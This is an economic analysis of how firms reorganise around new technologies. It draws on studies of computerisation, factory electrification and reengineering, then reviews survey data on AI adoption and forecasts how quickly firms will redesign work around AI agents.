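The 2002 study's main estimates come from about 250 firms, and it can't rule out that good managers both buy computers and reorganise well. But *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a separate study of 6,542 workplaces, also found higher productivity where redesign had followed computerisation.

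### Firms that installed enterprise systems

Enterprise systems offer a cleaner test because firms buy them on one known date and start using them on another. In *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (2006), Sinan Aral, Erik Brynjolfsson and D.J. Wu had both dates for several hundred firms. Performance improved after firms began using the software, not when they bought it. This makes it less likely that firms were just buying such systems when business was good, since the improvement would then have coincided with the purchase.

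Not every study found an immediate gain from use. In *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002), Lorin Hitt, D.J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou compared firms that had adopted these systems with firms that had not. Adopters did better on many financial measures, but their performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation. The stock market still valued adopters more highly, as if investors expected the slowdown to pass. The study had too little data from later years to show whether it did.

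Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Jeff Stratman followed listed companies for longer in *The Impact of Enterprise Systems on Corporate Performance* (2007). They found some improvement in profitability, which was stronger among early adopters, but none in shareholder returns. Late adopters may have gained less because their competitors already had similar systems.

### The electric factory

The economic historian Paul David had predicted this kind of delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he answered economists who wondered why the spread of computers wasn't showing up in productivity figures by arguing that electricity had been just as slow. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity supplied less than a tenth of the power in American factories in 1900, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

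A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, in an order that worked with the belts. Many early converts to electricity replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and left the shafts and belts in place. This saved some fuel, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, estimated that energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs.

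The larger gain came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. The full benefit required a new layout, and often a new building. Owners had little reason to scrap a sound old factory, and few engineers yet knew how to design the new kind.

David had only national and industry figures, because the government had destroyed the census records of individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead uses reports that North Carolina's labour department published from 1905 to 1926. The reports cover 714 cotton mills, of which 5% used electricity at the start and 83% at the end.

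Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. They used more power and more spindles per worker, but those additions explain little of the gain. They also did not make better cloth or run more night shifts. Damron concludes that most of the gain came from rearranging the factory, though he infers this by elimination, since the reports don't describe any mill's layout. Mills running entirely on electricity were well ahead of mills that had added it to steam or water power, which fits his inference.

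The parallel with AI agents is limited because today's firms already have the infrastructure they need. Factories more than 30 kilometres from a hydropower plant were no more likely to electrify than those much farther away, because the grid had not reached them. But Damron also found that mills with water power converted more slowly than mills with steam, and he attributes this to the money their owners had sunk in the old equipment. A company with twenty years of customised software is in a similar position.

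### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this history into a formula. Their starting point is that a firm reorganising its work produces two things at once. One is its normal output, which statisticians count. The other is intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and internal software, most of which they don't count. In a slightly simplified form:

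*measured growth = true growth + (r × ΔU) / Y − (φ × ΔI) / Y*

- Measured growth is the change in productivity in the official figures over a year, and true growth is the change after counting intangible capital properly.
- Y is the firm's measured output in the previous year.
- U is its stock of intangible capital in use, and ΔU the change in that stock.
- r is what each unit of that stock adds to output in a year.
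- I is the intangible capital the firm creates during the year, and ΔI the change in that amount.
- φ (phi) is the value of one unit of newly created intangible capital.

When a firm begins to reorganise, investment, I, jumps and the last term pulls measured productivity down. Later the firm stops investing and starts using the new process, so both terms push measured productivity up. Plotted over time, the line dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

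Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign a process for two years. Their work is valued at the output they would otherwise have produced, which is $1 million a year, or $2 million in total. The new process returns 30% a year on that $2 million.

| Year | Staff on redesign | Measured output | Measured growth | Uncounted redesign work |
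|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | −10% | $1.0m |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0m | 0% | $1.0m |
| 3 | 0 | $10.6m | +17.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.6m | 0% | 0 |

In year 3 the firm appears to grow by 17.8%. By the formula, 11.1 points of that come from ten people returning to their usual work (1.0 ÷ 9.0), and the other 6.7 points are the return on what they built (0.6 ÷ 9.0). True growth, as the formula defines it, is zero throughout.

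Although the dip is mostly a statistical illusion, the firm really is short $2 million, because its customers don't pay for redesign work. At $0.6 million a year, it needs another three years and four months to earn that back, so it breaks even more than five years after it started. At a 20% return, it would break even after seven years. With the original return, if the first attempt failed and the firm had to repeat the two years, as often happened at CIGNA, it would break even after almost eleven years.

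Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the United States and estimated that, by the end of 2017, productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, because those figures missed the intangibles that go with computers and software. They inferred firms' investment in intangibles from stock market valuations, so if investors were too optimistic about technology companies, the 15.9% is too high.

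### The dip in factories that use AI

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from American manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets, one covering about 28,500 plants in 2021 and the other about 55,000 firms. About 23% of plants used some form of AI that year, for tasks such as spotting defects in photographs and predicting when a machine would need repair. This was before ChatGPT and AI agents.

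McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI were less productive. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive, after controlling for size, industry, management, equipment and other software. When the researchers instead compared firms with their own earlier results, between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

A third method gave an estimated productivity loss of 44%, far above the 1.3% and 2% from the other two. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did. The first group used slightly more AI, by 0.08 units, and produced about 6% less per worker. If the extra AI caused that whole gap, a full unit would cut output per worker by more than half, and the same calculation for overall productivity gives the 44% loss. But if something else caused part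 of the gap, the method multiplies that part about twelvefold too.

In small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, expertise made no difference to AI use or productivity, which supports the method. But the 44% figure applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. All three methods point to an early loss, and one or two percent is the safer estimate of its size.

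Older businesses lost the most from adopting AI. Estimates from the 55,000-firm data imply that AI helped firms younger than about 13 years and hurt older ones, and the average firm was 25. Plants over 25 years old accounted for nearly all the loss among plants. Old plants that adopted AI also dropped practices that had helped them, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures and know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the old plants' loss.

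The recovery is less certain than the dip. From 2017 to 2021, firms with one unit more AI increased their employment by 0.8%, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Their revenue grew 0.5% more and their output per worker 0.3% more. Those gains make up only a small part of the earlier loss of about 2%, although the measures aren't identical. The figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, and McElheran and colleagues warn that they may overstate the gains.

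### Did the gains come from something else?

Strassmann (1995), in *The Roots Of Business Process Reengineering*, doubted that reengineering had produced any gains. He measured companies by economic value added, which is profit after tax minus the cost of the capital in the business. By that standard, 1,000 American industrial companies together lost $124 billion in 1991 and $77 billion in 1993. He attributed the improvement to lower interest rates, not to reengineering. His table mostly supports this. Over those two years the cost of capital fell by 1.5 percentage points and the return on capital rose by 0.8, so about a third of the improvement came from better returns.

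Strassmann also pointed out that the worst results were in industries that had embraced reengineering, namely cars, metals, computers and telephones. Between 1991 and 1993 the telephone companies' shortfall grew by about half, but the carmakers' shrank by more than 70%. Both industries were in trouble before Hammer's book appeared, and companies in trouble are the most likely to try drastic changes. Strassmann's figures stop in 1993, when Pacific Bell's regions had barely begun their pilots, so they come too early to show whether reengineering worked. He wrote that lasting gains remained to be seen.

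Other sceptics accept the gains but credit different causes. American productivity growth sped up after 1995. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to making and using information technology. Much of that came from chips rapidly getting cheaper and better, which did not require the firms that bought them to reorganise.

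McKinsey's research institute stressed the role of competition in its study of American productivity growth from 1995 to 2000. Wal-Mart was far more productive than other general retailers, which had to copy it or lose customers. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C.J. Krizan later found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones.

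Cheaper chips don't explain why some firms gained far more than others from computers available to all of them. The firm-level results also predate the boom, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt point out in *Beyond Computation*. Dedrick, Gurbaxani and Kraemer reviewed more than 50 articles in *Information Technology and Economic Performance* and found that a decade of research had consistently linked computers to higher productivity, after studies in the 1980s had found no connection.

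The retail finding is harder to answer, and it changes which firms gain. Wal-Mart combined computers with a redesigned supply chain, so redesign still mattered, but many of its rivals never made the change and their customers went elsewhere. An economy can reorganise through customers switching firms, even if most of its old firms never redesign their work.

### What the early winners had in common

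*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent adoption of digital technology, especially cloud computing and forecasting software, predicted which plants were early users of AI. High prior productivity and older in-house computers did not.

The kind of work mattered too. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow had an estimated loss about half as large as the average plant's, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their work is repetitive, which gives a prediction system plenty of similar cases to learn from. By analogy, a payables department with thousands of similar invoices is a better place to start using AI than a legal team with forty unusual contracts.

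Firms seeking growth lost less than those seeking savings. A one-unit increase in a firm's emphasis on new markets and products cut its early loss from about 2.5% to 1%. A low-cost strategy did not reduce the loss. Reengineering's sponsors mostly wanted savings, as do many of the executives now cutting jobs in anticipation of AI.

Early winners also had the money to wait for gains. In North Carolina, factories owned by corporations were much more likely to have electricity than those owned by partnerships or individuals, mainly because they had more capital. In the worked example, the firm is $2 million behind before it sees any gain, and a firm that can't borrow or draw on savings has to give up in year 2, after paying for nearly all of the redesign.

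## How far have firms reorganised around AI agents by late 2026?

By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and about half of American employees used it at work at least occasionally. Far fewer companies had rebuilt their work around it. In McKinsey's worldwide survey, a little over a quarter of the companies that used AI said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows. A study that applied a stricter test to the largest American companies found that about one in ten met it.

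### From any use to an effect on profit

The US Census Bureau, which has the broadest sample, asks American employers whether they used AI "in any business function" during the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% said yes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, citing a tracker that Goldman Sachs published on 1 December. A florist who asked a chatbot to write last week's advertisement would count as a yes.

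The polling company Gallup asks employees instead of employers, so its figures include people who use AI without their company's involvement. McKinsey mostly asks executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's latest annual survey, which collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. McKinsey defines agents in the usual way, as systems that carry out several steps on their own.

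*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, summarises a study of whether AI was "deeply integrated" in the business processes of S&P 500 companies. The S&P 500 includes only large listed American companies.

| Stage | Who the figure describes | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use by a firm | US businesses, late 2026 (Lichtenberg) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
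| Use by employees | US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | At least a few times a year | 53% |
| | | At least a few times a week | 32% |
| | | Daily | 16% |
| Agents beyond the pilot | Companies worldwide, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large companies, 22% of others |
| Redesigned work | AI-using companies worldwide, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | "Fundamentally" redesigned workflows because of AI | About 28% |
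| | S&P 500 companies, up to 2025 (*From the firm- to the application-level*) | AI deeply integrated in business processes | 11% |
| Effect on profit | Companies worldwide, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Any positive contribution to operating profit | 37% |
| | | At least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | 6% |

McKinsey reported redesign separately for its most successful respondents and for everyone else, so the 28% is a rough average of the two groups.

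A company that is "scaling" agents has moved past the pilot but may not have finished its rollout. Pacific Bell would have counted as scaling its Centrex process in early 1993, when several of its seven regions still had no pilot. Agents are also thinly spread within companies. Respondents most often reported scaling them in IT, at 12%.

The share of respondents who see an effect on profit is 37% and has not grown since 2025, although the share of companies scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. More companies reported a profit effect than reported redesigning work, so at least a quarter of those with an effect must have got it by adding AI to existing work. Most of these effects are probably small, since only 6% of respondents met McKinsey's higher standard.

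### Why the surveys disagree

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, more than three times the Census share. Most of that gap comes from differences in who answered the two surveys. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and about seven in ten of those who described their own use of AI were senior managers or executives. McKinsey adjusts its results for the size of each country's economy, but that doesn't make the companies surveyed typical of their countries.

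The Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses, down to the smallest employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 of them, roughly 10%, responded between November 2025 and early 2026, when the bureau added detailed questions about AI. If firms that use AI were more willing to answer, even the Census figure is too high. But responses from 117,000 businesses of every size are a much better guide to American firms than a survey of 1,719 people worldwide.

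*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025 to 2026, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. The weighted figure is higher because larger firms were more likely to use AI. For example, suppose nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 210, and only the large firm and one small one use AI. Then 20% of firms use AI, but they employ 73% of the workers. Neither of the paper's figures is the share of workers using AI, because a firm counts in full even if only its marketing team uses it.

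The Gallup and Census Bureau surveys differ less when both count by employee. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 41% of employees told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools to improve its practices. That is much closer to the Census Bureau's 32%, which counts by employee, than to its 18%.

Survey wording also affects the figures. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), use by that definition was in line with firms' own forecast of around 9% in mid-2025. A few months later, under the broader wording, it was 18%. Some of the increase was real, but because the question changed, the figures don't show that use doubled. The rise from 18% to 25% since then is a better measure of growth,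 because the question stayed the same.

EIG, an American economic research group, adds that some workers don't know they are using AI because it is built into specialised software (EIG 2026). A payables clerk whose accounting program now reads invoices automatically might tell Gallup in good faith that she never uses AI. Surveys can therefore understate adoption as well as overstate it, though they are unlikely to miss a redesign of the clerk's job.

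### Which industries and firms are furthest along

Computing and publishing firms lead, with more than 60% using AI in the latest Census figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a national rate of 19.8% in May. Among broader sectors, the rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

Industries rank in the same order by employee use of AI. In Gallup's results for August 2025, 76% of employees in technology used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 58% in finance, 38% in manufacturing, 37% in healthcare and 33% in retail (HR Grapevine, 2025). Overall use has since risen from 45% to 53%, which is too small a rise to have closed these gaps.

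Firm size matters nearly as much as industry. In May 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Use was growing only among firms with at least 20 employees. Among McKinsey's respondents, the share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies doing so stayed at about 22%. Larger companies also led reengineering in 1994.

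Firms use AI least where the best-known redesigns of the 1990s took place. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI most often apply it to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They apply it least often to distribution, production and sourcing, including the sourcing work that was part of the process Ford rebuilt. More than half of the firms use AI in three functions or fewer.

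The savings from AI may be in functions where few firms are scaling agents. McKinsey's respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, but about 5% or fewer were scaling agents in supply chains or manufacturing. The companies that report savings there may have unusually suitable work, so others might not save as much.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 66% of firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks they already do, and that AI-related job cuts occurred in 2% of firms. Firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more to integrate it, had more job cuts. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, employees' own use of AI for tasks had no significant link to cuts.

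### Does redesign make the difference?

Faster tasks often add little to a firm's output. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the user interface designer Jakob Nielsen imagines a process of ten steps that each take a tenth of the time. If AI doubles the speed of one step, the whole process takes only 5% less time. When the next step in a process was already the slowest, the work waits there. This would explain why 80% of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive, but fewer than half as many see any effect on their company's profit.

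McKinsey's survey offers some evidence that redesign helps. McKinsey classes 92 respondents as "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and describe its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. A year earlier, 55% of high performers reported such redesign.

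Those numbers imply that about 425 respondents had redesigned workflows, and that fewer than 70 of them were high performers. So about 16% of the redesigners got a large effect on profit, compared with about 2% of the rest. Most redesigners still haven't seen a large gain, though some may be in the dip of the J-curve.

The link doesn't prove that redesign caused the gains. High performers also spend more on AI, and are twice as likely to have senior leaders committed to AI and a way of measuring its effects. A company already making money from AI can more easily afford a redesign. The same person also answered both questions, and an executive proud of a redesign may overestimate its profits.

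### The start-up experiment

A randomised experiment avoids these problems, at least for start-ups. In autumn 2025, Kim, Kim and Koning registered a trial within an online training programme for founders (*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, 2025). They published the results in March 2026 as *Mapping AI into Production*.

The experiment covered 515 start-ups with a median team of four. Every start-up got the same technical classes and about $25,000 in credits for AI models and tools. The researchers grouped the start-ups by continent, early commercial progress and existing use of AI, then randomly assigned those in each group to treatment or control. Buteau reports a final split of 255 treated firms and 260 controls in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

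The two groups differed only in what founders studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group studied standard cases about finding customers and testing ideas, while the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised production around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

The treated start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, an average of 8.8 against 6.1, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to have paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted about 40% less outside investment, but their demand for labour did not change.

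Nielsen summarised the experiment as showing that start-ups that redesigned their workflows earned 90% more than start-ups that used AI mainly to speed up tasks, and Davenport repeated this. But the researchers only showed founders examples and encouraged them to look for more uses of AI. They did not assign any start-up to redesign its workflows. Some founders in the treatment group may have ignored the advice, and some in the control group may have redesigned their work without it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the workshops, not of redesign itself.

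The revenue gains were also very uneven, and were largest in the top tenth of firms. In a deliberately extreme example, 60 of 100 control firms earn nothing, 30 earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $10,000 each, for a total of $130,000. The 100 treated firms are identical except that the top 10 earn $21,700 each. Their total is $247,000, or 1.9 times as much, yet the other 90 earn what they would have earned without the treatment. In the real experiment, other start-ups gained as well, for example by winning customers, but the average doesn't mean that a typical start-up's revenue would double.

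The researchers registered revenue as a secondary outcome. Their main outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress and whether the start-up was still operating six months later. The published results also show improvement on AI uses and customers, so the finding doesn't depend on revenue alone. But the measurements cover only about ten weeks, and founders reported some of the data themselves.

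The bigger difficulty is applying the result to an established company. A founder with three colleagues can change everyone's job in an afternoon, whereas Pacific Bell first had to win over unions and regional managers. Buteau makes the same point about Fortune 500 companies.

Hammer's 1990 article, with its stories of Ford and Mutual Benefit Life, did much the same thing as the experiment's treatment. The results suggest that such examples are valuable to firms that can act on them quickly.

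### What redesign around AI looks like

The cases the founders studied are among the clearest accounts of the difference between adding AI to a process and rebuilding the process around it. FazeShift, a start-up that handles accounts receivable, began with an eight-step process in which clerks moved information between spreadsheets, accounting software, bank websites and email. It automated the whole sequence, where another firm might have only given the clerks an AI assistant to write the emails. AI collects the records, matches payments and contacts customers, and people deal only with the exceptions. This is close to what the rebuilt pump maker did with its purchases.

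Gamma, which makes presentation software, changed how it develops its product. Usually a product manager gathers feedback and writes a specification, then passes it to a designer, an engineer and a tester in turn. At Gamma, AI finds patterns in how customers use the product and generates new versions, so one manager can keep releasing features. The redesign also created work, because someone has to build tests to check whether the AI's versions are better.

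Neither of these accounts gives a before-and-after measure of cost or time. During the ten-week programme in autumn 2025, one start-up in the experiment built an AI process that classified work, checked compliance and priced bids. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that the start-up went from no revenue to $40,000, with four paying customers and no new technical staff. Another start-up, in field services, replaced the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules.

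The institute picked these two because they were striking, and $40,000 is a small sum. None of the four companies had to move a large workforce from an old process to a new one. Their cases are better evidence of what a new process can look like than of how long an insurer or a telephone company would need to adopt one.

Established companies mostly seem to be at an earlier stage. Bain's *AI Won't Transform Your Go-to-Market Until You Transform the Work* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,125 sales and marketing leaders in 40 countries. More than 90% of their organisations were experimenting with AI, but only a few were redesigning work. Bain says those few doubled AI's effect on their revenue, though it also sells consulting to help companies do this.

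### Davenport's explanation

Davenport, who helped start reengineering, gave an account in 2026 of why companies rarely redesign around AI. His first reason is that most companies, particularly American ones, don't think in terms of processes. They often don't know what their processes are, how well they perform or who is responsible for them. Some prefer the word "workflow" because "process" sounds bureaucratic.

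A company in this position doesn't know where to put an agent. The pump maker can easily buy an invoice agent because accounts payable has a manager and a budget. But nobody is in charge of the whole process from a shortage of seals to the final payment, so nobody can approve an agent that covers it. Davenport recommends process mining, which uses the records in a company's software to reconstruct how work moves through the company. This could shorten studies like the one each Pacific Bell region made before its pilot.

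Davenport expects implementation for a major process that crosses departments to take many months and cost many millions of dollars, and he says AI washing is much easier. Implementation can fail because managers withhold support, because of office politics, or because one human or technical part doesn't work.

Davenport gives no figures for how often each obstacle stops a project, and his article is an opinion piece by someone who also advises Deloitte. But the McKinsey results fit his account. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the survey's authors, concludes that the limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. Meanwhile, some technical obstacles are shrinking. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy a piece of software because coding agents let them build it themselves. Such agents would have been useful to Pacific Bell, which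 was still writing its programs after more than two years.

### Compared with reengineering in 1994

Four years after Hammer's article, between 69% and 83% of large companies told pollsters they were reengineering. About 28% of AI-using companies in McKinsey's survey say they have fundamentally redesigned workflows, four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At face value, these figures show redesign spreading more slowly this time.

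The two questions are too different to support that conclusion. The 1994 polls covered large companies and let them use the word "reengineering" loosely, while McKinsey's survey includes many smaller companies and uses the word "fundamentally". Agents are also newer than chatbots, so four years overstates how long companies have been able to build work around them.

The 1994 answers are more comparable to the share of companies that say they use AI. Both figures are high among large firms, and both include companies that have changed very little. Stricter tests give much lower figures in both periods. Only one of INPUT's 18 organisations accepted the strict definition of reengineering as practical, and AI is deeply integrated in the processes of 11% of S&P 500 companies. These are rough measures of different things, but both suggest that only a small minority of companies had made extensive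 changes.

Managers seem able to predict whether they will use AI, but they overestimate how soon it will change the organisation. American businesses' use of AI in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% now expect to be using it within six months. Lichtenberg describes these as additional firms, but the Census Bureau's forecasts normally include current users, so the expected rise is about three points. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

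Unlike reengineering, AI can enter a company through individual employees, who can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas no clerk could reengineer Ford's payables department on her own. Workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function over the same period. Staff who have used AI for a year know some of its mistakes before their employer authorises it to spend money. They may also have worked out undocumented shortcuts, which the company has to discover before it can redesign the process.

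## What pace does the record predict for AI agents?

Most large firms will probably have agents in routine use by 2028, but the typical firm will need until the early 2030s to get one redesigned process working everywhere it was intended. This forecast uses the reengineering record to estimate roughly how many firms start a redesign each year, how long an attempt takes, and how often it works.

### A model of 100 firms

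The model below is illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs for AI agents. It is more useful for showing how much each input affects the results than for giving exact results.

Take 100 large firms, none of which has yet rebuilt a process around agents. Each year 20 of them start a first redesign, at an even rate, so all 100 have started after five years. An attempt lasts a time d and works with probability p. A firm whose attempt fails starts again at once. After T years, up to five, the share of firms with one working redesign is:

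*share = 0.2 × [ p(T − d) + p(1 − p)(T − 2d) + p(1 − p)²(T − 3d) + … ]*

T and d are in years, and the sum stops when the next subtraction would give a negative number. The first term counts firms that succeeded on their first attempt, the second counts those that succeeded on their second, and so on.

The estimate of about 30 months for d is based on Pacific Bell's project. The shorter values, 18 and 9 months, are for cases where agents would save much or most of that time. A p of 0.5 matches CIGNA's first-attempt success rate, and 0.3 allows for companies with less talent for redesign.

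| Length of an attempt (d) | Chance that it works (p) | Working redesign after 3 years | Working redesign after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.5 | 5% | 25% |
| 30 months | 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
| 18 months | 0.5 | 15% | 46% |
| 18 months | 0.3 | 9% | 31% |
| 9 months | 0.5 | 32% | 70% |
| 9 months | 0.3 | 22% | 55% |

If each attempt takes 18 months and works half the time, 70 firms have had time to finish a first attempt by the end of year five, and 35 of them succeeded. Forty firms have had time for a second attempt. Half of them needed one, and 10 of those 20 succeeded. Ten firms have had time for a third, which adds about one more success, for a total of 46.

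The length of an attempt affects the five-year share more than its chance of success, p, does. Shortening an attempt from 30 months to 9 nearly triples the share when p is 0.5, partly because a firm that fails has time to try again. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the share by a quarter to two thirds.

Applied to the 1990s, the model estimates that 80% of large firms were reengineering four years after Hammer's article, within the 69% to 83% that pollsters found in 1994. If attempts took 30 months and half of them worked, only 15% of large firms would have had a working redesign by then. No survey measured that second share, so this comparison tests at most half of the model. But it shows how an idea can appear to be everywhere while few companies have made it work.

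### Repeated failures at one firm

The model gives every attempt the same, independent chance of success, whichever firm makes it. Real attempts aren't independent, because a firm often fails the second time for the same reason it failed the first, such as a purchasing manager who won't give up authority.

If half the firms succeed nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, the average first attempt still works half the time. But with nine-month attempts, the five-year share falls from 70% to 54%, because most of the firms still trying are the ones that usually fail. With 30-month attempts it stays at 25%, because no firm has time to finish a second attempt. Faster redesign therefore helps capable firms most and widens the gap between them and the rest.

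Firms also don't start again right after a failure. A failed project uses up money and its sponsor's credibility, and staff trust the next one less. If each firm waited a year after a failure, the figure for the nine-month case would drop from 70% to 57%.

However, two things could raise this estimate. CIGNA learned from its early attempts, so its chances of success presumably improved. Firms can also abandon bad attempts early. If firms with 18-month projects recognised a failure after nine months, the five-year share would rise from 46% to 56%. Cheap trials with agents could make it easier to stop early, provided managers are willing to admit that a project isn't working.

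### How much time can agents save?

Pacific Bell took nine months to reach its trial, six more to finish and analyse the trial and open a first regional pilot, and at least 15 more to reach the other regions. If agents had eliminated the first nine months and halved the next six, the project would still have taken at least 18 months. Finishing in nine months would have required persuading the regions and training their staff in well under a year.

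Agents differ from the computers of the 1990s in several ways that bear on this:

- An agent can help to write the software a new process needs, and to reconstruct the old process from a company's records.
- It can work through the screens of existing systems, so a firm may not need a long installation first.
- A firm pays for an agent mostly as it uses it, so it can test an idea without a large purchase. Heavy use still gets expensive. TechRadar's headline puts the coding-agent bills of top AI researchers at $23,000 a day.
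- Agents improve when the supplier releases a new model. A 1990s order system did the same thing every day until somebody reprogrammed it.
- That order system also gave the same answer to the same input. An agent may not, so somebody has to watch for new kinds of mistakes, and test again after each upgrade.

The best evidence for fast adoption is how quickly agents are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

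At that rate, the length of task an agent could handle would grow 32-fold during an 18-month redesign, from about three and a half working days to about five months. A firm that designed its process around what agents could do at the start would finish with an outdated design. It might be able to hand more of the work to the agent without other changes. But if the jobs and controls depended on the agent's early limits, the firm would have to redesign them again, and some firms will prefer to wait.

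The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, though, that is only about four months of progress.

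The trend's implications for office work are less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which lets developers train models on them. METR's update also included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Matching an invoice to a delivery is closer to checkable work than deciding whether to drop a supplier who keeps sending short shipments.

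Real work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's September figures imply that, at that success rate, agents could finish tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

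Naam derives his curve from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements. He also acknowledges objections that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. An 80% success rate is also a low standard for a company redesigning a process, because someone must find and fix the one task in five that fails.

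### The firms best placed to go fast

AI developers should be able to reorganise around agents faster than anyone else because their staff understand the technology, much of their work is code, and they have few old processes to replace. Their pace is a useful upper limit for other firms.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering a change might take only a minute, so the figure doesn't measure people's share of the work. But a person had to be available for each of those changes, much as a payables clerk must be available if every payment needs approval.

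Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident a month later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. An interview is weaker evidence than the lab's own report, but AI is developing fast enough that much could have changed in that month.

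OpenAI's experience is mixed too. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged results. In November, OpenAI said agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

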